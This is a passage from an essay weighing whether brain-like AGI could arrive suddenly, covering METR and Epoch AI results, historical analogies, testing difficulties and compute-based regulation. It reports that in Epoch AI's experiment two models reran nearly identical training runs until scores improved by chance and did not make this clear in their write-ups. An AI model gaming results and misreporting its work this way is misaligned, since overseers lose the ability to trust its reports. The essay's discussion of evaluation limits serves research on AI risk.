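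AI progress has not plateaued in the ordinary sense. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites figures from the evaluation group METR on how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase in four years. Agents have also improved at paid work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% thirteen months later.

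Thane Ruthenis, who shares some of Byrnes's doubts, grants that language models have contributed a mathematical result as big as one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But Ruthenis calls the result "conceptually stale" and thinks it significant that the models produced it before even a small new concept. This defence is coherent, but it relies on judging which ideas are new, and people can revise that judgement after each success.

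Byrnes's revised, more specific claim is that a language model can't build concept upon concept for months, because its weights stay fixed during use. Anything it discovers then has to fit in its context, the text it can take in at one time. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world but no new training data, and predicts that they would not invent science as humans did.

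No one can run that experiment, but there are smaller ones. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view, although practicing a game ten times is much less than learning new concepts over months.

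The best evidence for his view is Epoch AI's test of whether models can devise a training method as good as a recent human one they have never seen, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

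Two newer models also failed to fully match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that progress is concentrated in tasks whose results are easy to check.

These results support Byrnes's expectation that people, rather than language models, will find the next paradigm. But Epoch AI tested only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The difficulty of implementing a known idea is also weak evidence against Byrnes's forecast, which assumes that the details can be worked out quickly once the outline is clear.

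### Sudden and gradual change in other technologies

Byrnes concedes that a highly profitable technology rarely appears suddenly when someone could have built it years earlier. He names a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, nuclear chain reactions and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest where players tend to hit the ball. The bat and the wheeled suitcase show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but neither transformed an industry in two years or had thousands of well-paid specialists looking for it.

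The chain reaction is a closer parallel, because it has a threshold. If each splitting atom causes on average k others to split, then after n generations the reaction has changed in size by a factor of kⁿ. After 1,000 generations, a reaction with k = 0.99 has shrunk to 0.00004 of its starting size, while one with k = 1.01 has grown about 21,000-fold. The reactor therefore does nothing useful until a tiny improvement raises k above 1.

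But the physics advanced more abruptly than the technology. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, achieved a controlled chain reaction four years later and tested a bomb in July 1945, after an enormous industrial effort. Specialists knew from 1939 that a bomb might be possible, while most of the public learned of it from Hiroshima. A technology can therefore arrive suddenly for the public even when experts have had years of warning.

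Games are the usual example of sudden progress. A chess program first beat a human in a tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 30 years later. Yet once AlphaGo Zero's designers had the algorithm, the program went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to better than the best human between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt cautions that this makes the progress look too easy, because the strongest version used a bigger network and trained for much longer. Even so, progress can be faster once people have a method than while they are searching for it.

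The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the same kind of evidence in 2021. Christiano expected the world economy to double in four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought superintelligence could arrive before AI had changed the economy that much. AI investment since then fits Christiano's view better, but nearly all of it has gone into deep learning, so it is weak evidence about how a different algorithm would arrive.

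### Warning, testing and limits on compute

If Byrnes is right, the public would get little warning of brain-like AGI. He expects no product beforehand, because a group that needs few chips would need little early revenue, and its engineers would rather improve the system than sell it. He thinks researchers should work out how to make brain-like AGI safe while it still seems irrelevant. They couldn't count on early versions to help, since by the time those were good enough, turning them into superintelligence would be easier than the safety work.

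Testing would also be harder, because a brain-like system would keep learning and a test would measure only what it could do that day. A system that failed a hacking test on Monday might study the subject and pass on Friday. Rules that require testing before release also achieve nothing if the dangerous system exists before anyone plans to release it. Byrnes thinks a group with a secret and a clear lead could slow down to run more tests, but he expects this to gain months at best.

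The disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt matters most directly for regulation tied to compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AGI is 500 times lower. A threshold low enough to catch it would cover anyone training a model on ten good chips for a month, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups or people could train such a system once the method was known. On Greenblatt's view, the first version would need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes estimates, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the existing threshold would catch it. Compute rules are therefore still worth having, but they would protect against brain-like AGI only if Greenblatt is right.

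Byrnes also warns that campaigns against language models can backfire. Researchers who want to replace these models can present their work as the safer alternative, but he considers that work the most dangerous kind.

### Signs that might appear beforehand

A gradual arrival would be visible in products and revenue. A sudden one might still leave traces in research:

- A small system learns language and several unrelated skills from about as much experience as a child has, without human text to imitate.
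- Its performance rises much faster with extra compute than a transformer's does, even if it starts out worse.
- It works at an unfamiliar job for months and keeps improving without losing old skills.
- Neuroscientists begin to agree on what the layers of the cortex do, and a program based on their account performs a difficult task.
- Researchers in an obscure field stop publishing, or large companies suddenly hire them.

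Byrnes would expect some of these signs only weeks before superintelligence, if at all. The second sign is probably the most useful, because an evaluator could look for it now by running published small-scale methods with 10 or 100 times more compute. If Byrnes is right about how little compute is needed, those tests would be inexpensive to run, but one of them could also create the system the evaluator wanted advance warning of.
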